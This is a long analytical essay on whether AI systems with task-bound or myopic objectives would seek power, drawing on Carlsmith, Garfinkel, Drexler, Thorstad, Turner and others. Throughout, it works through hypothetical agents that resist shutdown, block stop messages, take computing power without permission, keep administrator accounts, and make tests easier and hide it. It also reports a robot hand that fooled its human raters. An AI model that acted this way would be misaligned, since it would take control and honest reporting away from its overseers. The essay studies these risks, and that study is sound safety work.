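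In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith calls the time horizon a weak point in the classic arguments, which often assume that an AI system will care about the entire future of everything it could affect. A company that wants help growing over the next five years has a reason to use a system with a five-year horizon, but that goal doesn't give it a reason to want an unlimited one. In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith sees no strong argument that unlimited horizons would be commercially useful. He adds that many tasks people want done are probably too short to encourage even highly capable agents to acquire resources on a large scale.

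Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more willing to expect open-ended goals, which have no limits in time or space. Their example is "maximize pleasure", as opposed to the closed-ended goal "have fun tonight". They need open-ended goals to answer the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, who objects that extreme power doesn't generally promote a goal better than moderate power. Extreme power would plausibly help a system maximize pleasure everywhere and forever. They cite Carlsmith's original report, among other work, to show that developers have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals. Carlsmith's later doubts weaken that support, since the commercial incentives he describes lead most clearly to goals with long but limited horizons.

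Goals with no time limit could still arise by accident. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that learns to be harmless and interprets this as minimizing harm even in the distant future. In a separate report on AI systems that fake good behaviour during training, Carlsmith argues that training systems to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to have goals about what happens after a training episode ends.

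Carlsmith also thinks people could get a lot of useful intellectual work from systems that care only about the near future. Such systems could, for example, look for hidden vulnerabilities in code or judge whether another system's proposed action is suspicious. If he is right, developers could use systems without long-term goals for some of the work of controlling more dangerous ones, as long as training didn't produce such goals anyway.

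## The case that talk of objectives misdescribes task-bound systems

The minimal and demanding readings differ on how long an objective must last, but under both, a planner has one. Some critics object to the word "objective" itself, because people who hear that a system "pursues objectives" tend to imagine something driven and single-minded. That image may lead them to expect the system to seek power, though nothing about planning implies that it will.

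A version of this objection appears in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its author does not doubt that a crafty, sentient AI intent on destroying humanity could do so, but asks whether we should reason about AI as though it had preferences. Ben Garfinkel made a more detailed case in his review of Carlsmith's report.

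### The couch potato and the rockets

In the review, which Open Philanthropy published with Carlsmith's replies, Garfinkel wrote that he was nervous about relying on the idea of an AI system's objectives. He argued that planning could in principle produce any behaviour, but that the word "objectives" makes readers think of behaviour that is "activist, single-minded, non-parochial".

His counterexample was a couch potato who spends most of the day at home playing video games, runs errands and occasionally sees friends. This person makes plans, such as when they consider going to the gym and decide to stay in, and they understand what power is good for. They therefore satisfy Carlsmith's conditions on planning and awareness, though few people reading those conditions would think of such a person.

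Suppose engineers want to build an AI system that behaves like a couch potato. If they have to find a set of objectives that balance out to produce this behaviour, while the system pursues each one to the extreme, the job sounds almost impossible. Garfinkel compares it to strapping thousands of powerful rockets to an object without making it move very far. If one rocket is in the wrong place, the object flies off.

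Garfinkel doubts that anything like this explains why real couch potatoes don't seek power. They aren't too stupid to seek it, and they don't discount the future at an enormous, constant rate. They have no goal of minimizing their effect on the world, and they are free to consider ambitious plans. It also seems wrong to say that a small change in what they care about would make them seek power. Garfinkel would rather talk about a system's behaviour and the learning and planning that shape it.

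The example also shows that a lasting goal isn't enough to make an agent dangerous. A couch potato might want a quiet life for the next forty years, and that goal doesn't make the person dangerous.

### Cheap power and a superhuman couch potato

Carlsmith accepted the example and listed confusion about "pursuing objectives" among the most likely ways his concepts could mislead. But he thought that couch potatoes do have objectives, such as eating snacks, watching good films and avoiding taxes, and that talking only about their behaviour could make it harder to predict what they will do. In a variant of his billion-dollar cheque example, he observed that most of them would do a few jumping jacks for the money. He thought this should make us wonder what they would do if other kinds of power became as easy to get.

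Carlsmith also thought Garfinkel's example was too easy. The important question is whether people can build something as harmless as a couch potato that also far outperforms humans at science, hacking, military strategy and persuasion. Such a system might be able to seize power with little effort. He conceded part of Garfinkel's point, though. Some excellent scientists and engineers are rather like couch potatoes, so it isn't hard to imagine increasing a system's technical ability without making it much more inclined to seek power.

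The jumping jacks example is weaker evidence than it seems, because accepting the money is legal and hurts nobody. It shows that couch potatoes like money when getting it takes almost no effort, but not that they would press a button that stole a billion dollars from strangers. Many people would refuse to press it however easy it was, which suggests that effort isn't the only thing keeping them from power.

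### Flaws that have nothing to do with power

Garfinkel thinks AI systems could have similar aversions. A system might consider killing its user or disabling its off switch and judge the idea so bad that hardly any benefit could outweigh it. Many people react this way to violence, even though violence was often advantageous in human evolution. Developers, by contrast, would almost never reward an AI system for violence, and they could regularly reward it for letting people turn it off.

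He also described a system with a flaw that gives it no reason to seek power. Its trainers want it to avoid harming people and to stay away from doors marked "FIRE EXIT". They penalize anything that resembles violence, so it learns to avoid violence in general. But the training environment has only one fire exit, and the system learns to avoid only that door. In a new building it sometimes walks through fire exits, but it still doesn't hurt anyone. Carlsmith's hypothesis about misaligned behaviour implies that cases like this should be rare, and Garfinkel didn't see why they would be.

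Carlsmith found the example useful. The system lacks a rule about its own conduct, and he agreed that a missing rule gives a system a less clear reason to gain power than a mistaken aim about outcomes would. His definition of objectives deliberately covers both rules and aims, and he said the matter needed more clarity. This concession is significant because some flawed "objectives" in his sense may fall outside the argument about the usefulness of power.

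Carlsmith still saw problems with training systems to dislike power. A system that has learned not to kill people might put them in cryonic storage instead. Developers also can't penalize everything that increases a system's power, because they want it to keep running and to learn useful things.

Carlsmith's larger worry was that trainers would reward good behaviour that came from bad motives. For example, a system that wants to learn as much science as possible might work out that it will learn more in the long run if it behaves well until nobody can stop it. Carlsmith said he would feel a lot better if he knew this would never happen. Like the hypothetical system that Ngo, Chan and Mindermann describe, this one needs an aim that extends beyond training, so Carlsmith's reply here depends on something closer to the demanding reading.

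Garfinkel asked how natural a failure power-seeking would be. He compared plane crashes, which happen unless engineers work hard to prevent them, with exploding trousers, which no sensible way of making trousers would produce. He thought it was an open question which of these a useful AI system that kills everyone would resemble more. Carlsmith replied that many people worry because they think seeking power comes naturally to planners, and that if they are wrong, "things are really looking up".

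### The reviewers' estimates

Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at 0.4%, compared with about 5% in the 2021 draft of Carlsmith's report. David Thorstad, who also reviewed the draft, gave a far lower figure. He asked for more clarity about agentic planning and a stronger positive argument for instrumental convergence. The table shows their probabilities for each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true.

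| Premise | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 30% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 40% | 15% | 0.1% |
| Unintended power-seeking causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 30% |
| It permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% | 30% | 0.5% |
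| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 98% |
| All six | about 5% | 0.4% | 0.00002% |

Garfinkel called the third premise the most important point of disagreement, and his doubts about objectives bear most directly on that premise. But if he had accepted Carlsmith's 40% for it and changed nothing else, his total would have risen only to about 1.1%. Much of the remaining gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's comes from his view that APS systems are less likely to arrive by 2070. Soares put the chance of catastrophe above 77%.

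### Pseudo-agents

Some arguments for AI risk assume a much more specific kind of agent than Carlsmith's: a utility maximizer, which scores every possible outcome by a single fixed function and always takes the action with the best expected score. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) points out that many such agents would have a reason to control anything that affected their scores. For example, someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could settle for red cubes, but they would still compete if there weren't enough energy for both projects.

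Grace uses the term "pseudo-agents" for machines that push towards goals without being utility maximizers. People are pseudo-agents too, because no physical system can do all the calculations that true maximization requires. Some systems come closer to maximizing than others. An ordinary thermostat is at one end of the range. A system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, paying for research, influencing the owner's culture and building a mining empire is near the other end.

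"Weak" pseudo-agents are less like maximizers than people are. For example, a household robot might keep a house tidy by following a huge number of rules about how to move in each situation. It wouldn't look for unusual ways to tidy, and it might fail in an unfamiliar house. It also wouldn't tend to make itself more consistent unless one of its rules happened to have that effect.

This robot isn't a planner in Carlsmith's sense, so it doesn't count against his argument. Grace's example of systems that try to make Walmart profitable is more relevant. They forecast the market and make strategic plans, but they don't develop nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because their designers built them to follow a different pattern of behaviour. Their objective could last for decades, so if they are safe, it is because of which plans they consider or accept.

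Grace expects economic pressure both towards and away from systems that behave like maximizers. Companies want to give a system an objective and have it work out the steps, which favours systems closer to maximizers. But if maximizers tend to cause disasters when their goals are slightly wrong, they should also cause smaller unpleasant surprises, which would give customers a reason to avoid them. Employers similarly often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. Grace adds that the market would probably still produce more agency than is best for society, because some of the harm would fall on people other than the buyers.

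Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that the argument doesn't need utility maximizers. They count a system as goal-directed if it fairly reliably achieves some objective, and they think the danger depends on how hard the objective is. A system can drive a car across town without any strange plans. But a system that reliably achieves something all of humanity has failed to achieve must, almost by definition, find a new way to do it, and Jenner and Treutlein think most new ways would involve steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people. They expect people to keep setting harder goals. Some, such as preventing all disease, are hard in themselves, while others, such as winning an election, become harder once the other side also has a powerful AI system.

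They agree with Grace that people probably won't build systems they know will turn out badly. But people might not notice things going wrong, or safety methods might work up to some level of ability and then suddenly fail.

On this view, it hardly matters whether a system keeps its goal after the task. But a new method does not necessarily give anyone more power. A proof of a theorem that no mathematician has been able to prove would be new, but every step would still be mathematics. The view is more convincing for goals that require changing a large part of society, as preventing all disease might. Jenner and Treutlein admit relying on "fuzzy intuitions" when they judge that the hardest goals, such as permanently stopping anyone else from building destructive AI, would lead to catastrophic plans by default.

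### Services with a fixed end

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks developers can avoid the problem by building systems that perform limited tasks. In his EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he described AI systems as services that do roughly what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". In a report of the same name, Drexler (2019) argued that such services could together do almost everything people want from a general AI system.

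Drexler bases part of his argument on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Writers on AI risk use the thesis to argue that a highly intelligent system could have a terrible goal, but Drexler points out that such a system could equally have a small one. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, and a more intelligent version needn't have a larger goal. Acquiring resources for the long term would waste effort and bring such a system no net benefit, so training for efficiency could remove that behaviour, along with any planning that didn't help with the task.

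A task-bound system could still know a great deal. A good translation system, for example, may have to understand chemistry, sport and human motives. Drexler concludes that developers can give a system broad knowledge of the world without giving it broad goals.

Larger projects can consist of many limited tasks. One service might ask users what they need, another might select a suitable system, and others might supply resources, check the results or develop a better version. Each has to finish without undue cost or delay. Drexler accepts that the whole collection would tend to survive, improve its technology and gain resources, much as an economy does. He calls these tendencies "tropisms", after the way plants grow towards light, and warns against mistaking them for a will. He also lists the risks of such a world at length, including bad actors with access to powerful services.

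The translation example is limited because a translator isn't a planner in Carlsmith's sense, so a service that plans is a harder test. Drexler argues that even high-level engineering design breaks down into separate subtasks that don't resemble an agent. But he also mentions a problem that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky raised around 1990. A system that wanted only to play the best possible game of chess could have a use for every resource it could reach, since it could turn them all into chess-playing machinery. The task is narrow, but nothing in it limits the time or resources. In Grace's version of the example, the game is timed, and someone who cares most about winning it shouldn't spend the game gathering resources to invest in better chess-playing.

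In *The Resource Frame*, an essay he revised in January 2026, Drexler describes current AI systems as having "responsive agency", meaning they apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or role. Training adjusts them to do tasks well and, unlike evolution, doesn't reward them for surviving. A system that has learned to win a game, for example, hasn't thereby learned to want to play often, or at all. Drexler allows that language models can pick up goal-directed behaviour from human writing, but he thinks developers can change a learned pattern more easily than a basic drive.

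The essay accepts that instrumental convergence holds for systems that act on final goals rather than merely reasoning about them. A footnote treats final goals as long-term "by definition". This excludes short-term goals, although winning this afternoon's chess game could be a final goal in the usual sense.

Drexler also argues that his opponents have the heavier burden of proof, because they must show that every sufficiently capable AI system becomes a dangerous agent, while he needs to show only that some designs remain steerable. That argument may work against people who think disaster is inevitable, but Carlsmith claims much less. His third premise concerns only how hard safe designs are to build, so it could be true even if such designs exist. To answer Carlsmith, Drexler has to show that companies would find limited services about as useful as more autonomous systems.

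### Planning ability without desires

A system can also plan for a goal that someone else supplies. A company might tell a management consultant what it wants, get back a plan, and have its own staff carry it out. The consultant doesn't need to share the company's goal. An AI system could play the same role, as a navigation program already does for drivers.

People can plan for goals they don't have. A homeowner can work out how to break into her own house without wanting to burgle it. She presumably does want to know which locks to replace, so the example doesn't prove that anyone can plan without wanting anything. The company's main concern is whether the consultant has some other goal that affects the advice. A consultant who never suggests anything illegal will give different advice, but this would hardly help the consultant gain power. One who secretly wants to run the company is much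 more worrying. Developers might find it hard to train a strong general planner without accidentally giving it a goal of its own.

Even if these arguments succeed, people can combine the parts into a planner. Carlsmith's definition explicitly allows this, as in his example of an automated chief executive. If software carries out every plan automatically, keeping the goal in a separate component makes it easier to find and replace but doesn't protect against a badly chosen goal. If the goal is a written instruction and no other part has a goal of its own, deleting the instruction leaves the system without a goal.

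Garfinkel thought this kind of structure might matter more than Carlsmith's report suggested. Developing the International Space Station took thousands of people and many pieces of software, and he expected AI systems that automated such work to consist of many distinct parts. Problems might then come from how people had connected the parts, and the history of institutions might be a better guide than human psychology. Keeping people involved in decisions would also be more promising, and he was more optimistic about such a world.

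Carlsmith shared that optimism. He noted that Google is an agent in some sense, but that anyone who predicted its behaviour as if it were an enormous person would often be wrong. He thought having many parts mattered only if it helped people understand or control the system. Much of the useful thinking might happen inside parts that nobody had designed by hand. Developers might be able to keep those parts myopic and still combine them into a capable planner.

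### Whether a task works like a subgoal

When a goal is only a step towards something else, it usually has unstated limits. Suppose a gardener waters her beans because she wants a good harvest. Flooding the bed would water the beans but also wash away the seedlings next to them, so she uses a watering can. If it starts to rain, she stops. If watering the beans were her final goal, she would have no reason to spare the seedlings.

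Most tasks that people give to AI systems are steps in this sense for the people who assign them, but the system may not treat them that way. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to free up space on a server by five o'clock so that the server can keep running the next day. Deleting the backups would be the quickest method. If the agent ranks its options only by how much space is free at five, it has no reason to keep the backups, and they will still be gone after its objective lapses.

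An agent that treated the task as a step in the company's plans would leave the backups alone. Backups are useful only if something goes wrong later, so this agent's objective must give some weight to what happens after five o'clock, even if the objective itself lapses when the job is done. The limits also depend on the larger goal. If the gardener wanted to ruin her neighbour's garden, she would be careful with the watering can only when that helped her ruin it.

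## Which instrumental incentives survive when the objective ends with the task

In Stuart Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stay on until the coffee arrives, even if it doesn't value its own existence, because it can't fetch coffee when it is switched off. Gaining extra resources, hiding its plans, keeping power and preserving its goal could also help it. If the objective ends with the task, the reasons for some of these disappear at the end, and others may never be strong enough to act on. But one difficult task can give an agent as much reason to seek power as a lifetime of easy ones.

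### Survival

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) gives a more exact version of the coffee argument. Some goals require an agent to keep running for a certain period with its objective unchanged. Shutting the agent down before that period ends lowers its expected success "by entailment", so the argument doesn't depend on which goals AI systems tend to have.

Clark treats possible interference as an expected loss, equal to the chance that people will intervene multiplied by what the agent loses if they do. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each minute that somebody will switch off a delivery robot. On a five-minute errand, the robot's expected loss is about 0.5% of a delivery. On an eight-hour job that counts only if the robot finishes it, the expected loss is about 38% of the job.

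According to Clark, resisting interference can be worthwhile only if the expected loss from interference is more than c/q, where c is what the agent loses by resisting and q is the probability that resisting works. If disabling the switch loses the robot the equivalent of 0.02 tasks and works half the time, the expected loss from interference has to exceed 4% of a task. The robot would therefore leave the switch alone during the errand but might disable it during the eight-hour job, and interference would cause it no loss after either task ended.

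Even before the task is done, the agent may not need to survive. Clark excludes goals that an agent can delegate, since they take time but don't require that particular agent to keep running. If a second robot can bring the coffee, the first has a reason to make sure the job gets done, but not necessarily to do it itself. It might leave good instructions or start a copy of itself on a computer that nobody is watching.

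Clark also assumes that the agent doesn't expect people to correct its mistakes. If the robot might have picked up a cup of cleaning fluid, and people usually intervene to correct mistakes like this, a working switch makes the robot more likely to succeed.

Without assumptions about the task, the case for expecting an agent to try to survive is fairly weak. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow studied agents with randomly selected desires and, as Clark notes, concluded that we shouldn't give better than even odds that such an agent will make choices that promote its survival.

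A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, concerns an agent that can affect whether somebody presses its shutdown button. Under Thornley's assumptions, the agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when it stays unpressed, and will try to get it pressed if it prefers what it expects after shutdown. An agent that has finished its only task prefers neither outcome, so the theorem gives it no reason to do either.

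This indifference makes shutdown easier, but it doesn't make the agent helpful. If the switch breaks after the coffee arrives, the robot has no reason to repair it or tell anyone. The argument also doesn't apply to tasks without a clear finishing point.

### Resources

Suppose an agent has a 0.90 chance of completing a task with the computers it already has. Taking over extra computing power would raise that chance to 0.98, but there is a 5% risk that its operators will notice and shut it down before it finishes the task. Whatever the outcome, the attempt also reduces the agent's payoff by 4% of the value of completing the task.

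For one task, the attempt is worth 0.95 × 0.98 − 0.04 = 0.891. Abstaining is worth 0.90, so the agent abstains. If its objective covers n such tasks, and the extra computing power would help with all of them, the attempt is worth 0.931n − 0.04 and abstaining is worth 0.90n. The attempt is worth more when 0.031n is greater than 0.04, which is true for two or more tasks.

| Tasks the objective covers | Expected completions if the agent abstains | Expected completions, less the fixed cost, if it makes the attempt | Highest risk of shutdown worth taking |
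|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.891 | 4.1% |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.822 | 6.1% |
| 10 | 9.00 | 9.27 | 7.8% |
| 100 | 90.00 | 93.06 | 8.1% |

The last column rises quickly at first and then hardly at all. Without the fixed cost, the agent would break even at a risk of 8.2% for any number of tasks, because more tasks increase its possible gain from the computing power and its loss from a shutdown by the same proportion. In this example, persistence matters only because of fixed costs and delay.

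Delay can matter much more than the fixed penalty did here. If the attempt has no penalty but takes as long as one task, the agent can expect 0.931(n − 1) completions, which is more than 0.90n only when there are at least 31 tasks.

Gains do not add up across separate objectives, as with the daily batches of land records. Under the original numbers, an agent that got a new objective for each task would still abstain on its thousandth task, but it would change its decision if a single assignment contained two tasks.

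A single task can also be enough to make the attempt worthwhile. If the risk of shutdown were 3% instead of 5%, the attempt would be worth 0.911 for one task. The difficulty of the task matters even more. If the agent had only a 0.10 chance of success with its own computers, the attempt would be worthwhile for one task even at an 85% risk of shutdown. These results assume that the agent does not object to taking computing power without permission.

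### Discounting and the power-seeking theorems

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, researchers usually represent concern for the future with a discount factor, γ. A reward k steps away counts γᵏ times as much as an immediate one. With a factor of 0.9, a reward 50 steps away keeps about 0.005 of its value, so an agent would need about 194 units then to give up one unit now. With a factor of 0.99, the reward keeps about 0.61 of its value, and the agent would need only about 1.7 units.

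Discounting differs from having a deadline. An agent with a ten-day task may give day ten as much weight as day one and give day eleven none, whereas a discounting agent gives each successive day slightly less weight, but never zero.

The discount factor plays a complicated part in the best-known theorems about power-seeking, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward. As Thorstad explains, they define the power of a state s as

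Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the most value the agent could get starting from s, R(s) is the reward for its current state, and E is an average over the reward functions it might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

This definition includes the discount factor γ, but two of the main theorems hold for any γ below 1. Roughly, they show that a state with more options has at least as much power under most ways of assigning rewards, and that moving to such a state tends to be optimal. So even a very short-sighted agent might seem to have a reason to avoid shutdown.

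A small example shows how weak that reason can be. An agent can enter a permanent shutdown state or a room, where it can stay at the entrance or move to either of two other places and remain there. Shutdown and the three places are randomly assigned four different rewards. If γ is close to 0, the agent effectively compares only shutdown and the entrance, so it avoids shutdown half the time. If γ is close to 1, it chooses shutdown only when shutdown has the highest of the four rewards, so it avoids shutdown three quarters of the time.

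Turner and colleagues' more worrying claims concern agents with long horizons. Their claim about avoiding shutdown applies to agents that maximize average reward over time, without discounting. They also conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but only when the discount factor γ is close to 1.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended this work in 2023 to agents that learn a goal in training and then face a new situation. Their argument swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. As Thorstad notes, the result holds only if the agent discounts future rewards sufficiently little. Otherwise, the agent might give more weight to the rewards it gets before reaching that state.

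These theorems are hard to apply to a task-scoped objective, which assigns the same value to every state after the task, including shutdown. If developers deliberately build agents with this unusual pattern of rewards, we can't infer much about those agents from a result about most possible patterns. Thorstad makes a broader objection of this kind.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models an agent that makes a finite series of choices, without discounting, and cares only about the final outcome. The agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney proves that if a new position extends this range in every direction, an agent with almost any preferences will choose it and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. In the resource example, which is a simple case, the highest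 acceptable risk without a fixed cost is (0.98 − 0.90)/0.98, or 8.2%.

Tarsney's model has no time horizon, but an agent's preferences over outcomes can have the same effect. Consider three outcomes:

- The coffee arrives and the robot stays on.
- The coffee arrives and the robot shuts down.
- The coffee never arrives.

A robot that cares only about the errand is indifferent between the first two. Before the delivery, more power could make the coffee more likely to arrive. Afterwards, the third outcome is impossible, so no new position can extend the robot's options in every direction and the strong theorem no longer applies. The robot might still gain the power to decide whether it stays on, but this is worthless to it. Under Tarsney's weaker theorem, agents with randomly generated preferences are more likely than not to choose a position that adds options without removing any, but this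 robot's preferences aren't random.

Tarsney thinks these results are most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Most agents would have an incentive to seek such power unless it meant giving up a lot or their prospects were already very good. It could only slightly improve the prospects of an agent with a 90% chance of finishing its task, but it could greatly improve those of an agent with a nearly impossible task, even one with no interest in what happens afterwards.

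### Concealment

A system might hide something to prevent people from interfering with its current task, or hide its real aims so that people will trust it with more power later.

A task-scoped objective can easily justify the first kind of concealment. In one experiment that Carlsmith describes, people gave feedback on a robot hand's attempts to grasp an object, and the system learned to place the hand so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The trick worked as soon as somebody approved it, so the system didn't need a goal that lasted beyond that approval.

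A coding agent could be in a similar position if its objective is to have software pass its tests by five o'clock. If it has made the tests easier, it has a reason to hide this until five. After that, the objective gives it no reason to lie. Users might therefore get more honest answers by asking about the work after the task ends. This wouldn't help if the objective also depended on the user's opinion the next morning, or if the agent wanted to get more work.

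A system has an incentive to hide its real aims to win trust only if its objective extends past the current task, as in the hypothetical case of a system that behaves well until its training is over. Heavy discounting also removes most of this incentive. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward that comes only after 50 steps of good behaviour is worth about 0.5% of its full value at the start, so almost any loss of reward along the way would outweigh it.

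### Keeping power

An agent with a task-scoped objective may have a reason to gain power for the task, but no reason to keep it afterwards. Carlsmith suggests that short-sighted agents are more likely than agents with longer horizons to give up power once they are done with it.

In the resource example, the agent tries to take the extra computing power when it has two or more tasks, because it can keep using that power from one task to the next. If it had to take the power again for each task, it would lose a fixed 0.04 each time and gain at most 0.031, so the attempt would never be worthwhile, however many tasks there were.

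But an agent that no longer needs its power also has no reason to give it up. Suppose an agent creates an administrator account so that it can install an update. Deleting the account takes a little extra work and doesn't improve the update, so the agent leaves it in place. The next agent can then use the account without the effort or risk of creating one. A series of agents could build up a lot of access to a company's systems even though none of them had the goal of keeping any. Developers could make deleting such accounts part of each task, or give agents only permissions that expire automatically.

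### Carlsmith's case for and against relying on myopia

In his 2021 report, Carlsmith gives a practical reason to try myopic objectives, besides the weaker incentive to seek power. Developers might find a short horizon easier to produce and check than a full set of good values, because they would only have to control one fairly simple feature of the objective.

Carlsmith thinks myopia might well help, but the protection weakens as systems get faster. In the resource example, an attempt that took as long as a whole task was worthwhile only when there were at least 31 tasks. If the attempt took a hundredth of that time, with no other fixed penalty, it would be worth about 0.92 for a single task, compared with 0.90 for abstaining.

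Time limits can also fail unexpectedly. Carlsmith mentions that a system might stop and start its internal clock. If its objective lasted until the clock reached a certain time, stopping the clock would give it longer to work.

Demand for automating long-term projects is another difficulty. Myopic systems could do parts of these projects, including drafting long-term plans, while people made the decisions that connected the parts. But Carlsmith expects competition to favour fuller automation, since people would slow the work down.

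Training might also produce a longer horizon than developers intended. Carlsmith describes a system that learns to reach the exit of a maze. If a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze, the system may learn to look for green arrows instead. Similarly, if every training task ends after an hour, an objective that ends after an hour and one that continues indefinitely might lead to identical behaviour and earn the same reward. Carlsmith thinks that training on tasks with many steps is likely to produce longer horizons by default.

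### Conditional objectives

An agent can have a reason to prevent people from cancelling its task before it is finished. Suppose an agent files ten invoices an hour, and its objective is to file as many as possible while the instruction to do so stands. After three hours, its manager tries to send it a message telling it to stop. The agent scores 30 if the message arrives, but it can score 80 by blocking the message and working for eight hours in total.

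A conditional objective removes this incentive. The agent's goal is to do the job well for as long as the instruction stands, and a shorter job doesn't count as worse. Filing 30 invoices in three hours is then as good as filing 80 in eight, because in both cases the agent has done all it could in the time it had.

Thorstad explains conditional preferences with a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than leave it, but when Thorstad tells the dog to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it and does. An AI system could similarly prefer to continue its work if nobody objects and to stop if somebody does.

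Thorstad uses this example to question how far Thornley's theorem supports arguments for existential risk. The theorem describes what an agent prefers when nobody has made a request, but a request to stop can be evidence that continuing would be dangerous. An agent may also care about respecting people's wishes, in which case disabling the shutdown button after a request is worse than disabling it without one. That preference conflicts with Thornley's assumption that, all else being equal, the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button.

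Evidence that its work is dangerous gives an agent a reason to stop only if its objective includes that danger. A coding agent whose objective counts only the free space on a server at five o'clock has no reason to stop when warned that its work could harm people.

The dog example also leaves out the possibility that a dog that always drops its food when asked might run out of earshot before anyone can ask. An AI system could similarly block messages from its users. Thorstad's definition of the shutdown problem therefore separately requires that agents not try to prevent shutdown requests. The invoice agent with a conditional objective can meet this requirement more easily, since it gains nothing from extra time.

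Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested a similar idea in 2026, building on Thornley's work. They trained agents that were meant to have no preference between histories of different lengths. The agents collected coins on a grid and could press a button to make the game last longer. The researchers measured usefulness by comparing the number of coins an agent collected with the most it could have collected in a game of the same length. They also measured neutrality, which was highest when the agent was equally likely to end up with each possible length. The agents scored close to the maximum on both.

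Thorstad objects that neutrality can make agents much less productive. Suppose a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 101. An agent that always extends the game can collect 101 coins, while a perfectly neutral one averages 51. Taken literally, neutrality would also give a delivery robot no reason to charge its battery so that it doesn't stop halfway through a job.

This drawback may be acceptable for many limited tasks, since people can decide how long the agent should run and make sure the battery is charged. It would be more serious for a job in which the agent had to keep itself running without supervision.

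Clark acknowledges that agents like these fall outside the argument in *The Veto Variable*, which assumes that an agent can rank any two outcomes. An agent with no preference between a short history and a long one doesn't fit that assumption.

### Goal preservation and the timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that a rational agent doesn't have to preserve its goals, even lasting ones. They distinguish choosing suitable means to an end from having good reasons for the end itself, and instrumental convergence concerns only the means. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to any goal it still has.

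For example, suppose an agent wants to translate a two-volume novel and finishes the first volume on Monday. That night, it can either confirm its goal or let it lapse. If the goal lapses, nobody will translate the second volume, yet at no point does the agent fail to achieve a goal it still has. It hasn't failed on Monday night, and by the time it ignores the second volume on Tuesday, it no longer has the goal.

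The most natural reply is that the agent makes its mistake on Monday night, when it still wants both volumes translated and knows that this won't happen unless it confirms the goal. Someone who needs to drive to work tomorrow but pours away their petrol tonight makes their mistake tonight, even though they won't be late until morning.

Southan, Ward and Semler agree that it would normally be irrational for an agent to throw away something it needed for a goal. But they make an exception when that thing is the goal itself, because the agent won't have the goal by the time it fails. This exception is hard to defend if the agent wants the whole novel translated, because letting the goal lapse leads to a worse result by that standard, and the agent knows this when it chooses. The exception makes more sense if the agent wants to translate the novel only for as long as it has that goal, because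 losing the goal then doesn't make the result worse by the agent's standard.

The disagreement is partly about how an agent evaluates the future. If it judges every future day by its current goal, the translator would confirm that goal, because two translated volumes are better than one. If it instead judges each day by the goal it has on that day, it would have no reason to protect its current goal, but it might want to replace it with a very easy one, such as leaving every page blank. Under either method, the agent still cares about some changes to its goals.

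Gallow finds that rational agents with randomly selected desires are biased towards preserving those desires, as one would expect of agents that judge the future by their present desires. Tarsney's model can't help settle whether agents have this bias, because its agents are certain that their preferences won't change.

In presenting the timing problem, Southan, Ward and Semler claim only that instrumental rationality doesn't require AI systems to keep their goals. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely, and they don't predict that AI systems will abandon their goals. An AI system could still protect its goals for other reasons, such as habits it learned in training.

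With a task-scoped objective, this dispute matters only until the task is finished. Even if the critics of the timing problem are right, the translator has no reason to preserve its goal after it completes the second volume. Developers can avoid resistance by waiting until then to give it a different goal. They could not do this if the agent had a lasting goal of translating as many novels as possible.

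## Whether a finite task can still reward unlimited effort

A robot that has delivered coffee can never be completely sure that it has succeeded. Its camera might be faulty, or the cup might contain tea. If its objective is to make success as likely as possible, it can nearly always find more to do, and extra resources would help. It would have no further use for power if it knew that the coffee had arrived.

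### The last tenth of a percent

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagines an AI system whose only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. The system could keep working after making the last one, even though the fixed number seems to rule out turning everything within reach into paperclips. It might have miscounted, or its memories of the work might be false. Because it has no other goal, checking again always looks better than stopping, and it could build more and more sensors and computers to check with. *Superintelligence 12*, an online summary of Bostrom's argument, observes that an agent whose goal is to make only ten paperclips has the same reason to keep going.

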